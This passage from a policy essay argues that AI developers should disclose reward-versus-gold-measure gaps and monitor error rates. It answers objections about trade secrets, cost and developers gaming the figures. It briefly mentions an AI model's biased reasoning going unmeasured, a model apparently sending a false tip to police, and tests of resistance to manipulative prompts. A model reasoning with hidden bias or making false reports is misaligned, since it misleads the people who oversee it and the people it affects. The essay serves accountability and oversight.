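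"Not measured" should be an acceptable entry. Before the summer of 2026, it would have been Anthropic's accurate entry for biased reasoning, and it would have shown outside evaluators where to look.

### Objections to disclosure

Companies can object that the reward is a trade secret. This objection is fair for the details of the training signal, which competitors could copy, but much weaker for the size of the gap or a monitor's error rate. The developer can show the signal to a regulator in confidence, as the EU rules already provide, and publish the rest. California also lets companies redact trade secrets if they describe and justify what they left out, as far as they can without revealing the secret. Without that explanation, a redaction is hard to interpret. For example, the table of contents in one of Anthropic's risk reports lists an appendix only as redacted, so readers cannot tell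 from that entry what kind of information is missing.

Cost is a bigger problem for the gap than for the other items, because a competent team should already know those. Measuring the gap requires an expensive gold measure, but only on a sample. Having physicians grade a few hundred answers once would cost little compared with training a leading model. A small developer could enter "not measured" and let its customers decide whether that matters.

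A developer could also game the disclosure. If it publishes its test questions, they may end up in training data and make the monitor's results look better than they should. The developer can avoid this by publishing the monitor's error rates but not the questions. OpenAI did something similar when it tested resistance to manipulative prompts, taking half of the prompts from an attacking program that had not supplied any training data. A developer could instead choose an easy target and report an impressively small gap. No form can prevent that, but if the target is stated precisely, customers can at least see that it is not the one they care about.

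Disclosure can also hurt the companies that search hardest for problems. Anthropic reported the false tip itself and the police publicly criticized it, while a company that never searched its logs would have had nothing to report. If buyers and regulators treat a blank entry as a clean record, developers will have a reason to leave entries blank. Buyers and regulators should treat "not measured" as worse than a mediocre figure that someone has checked.
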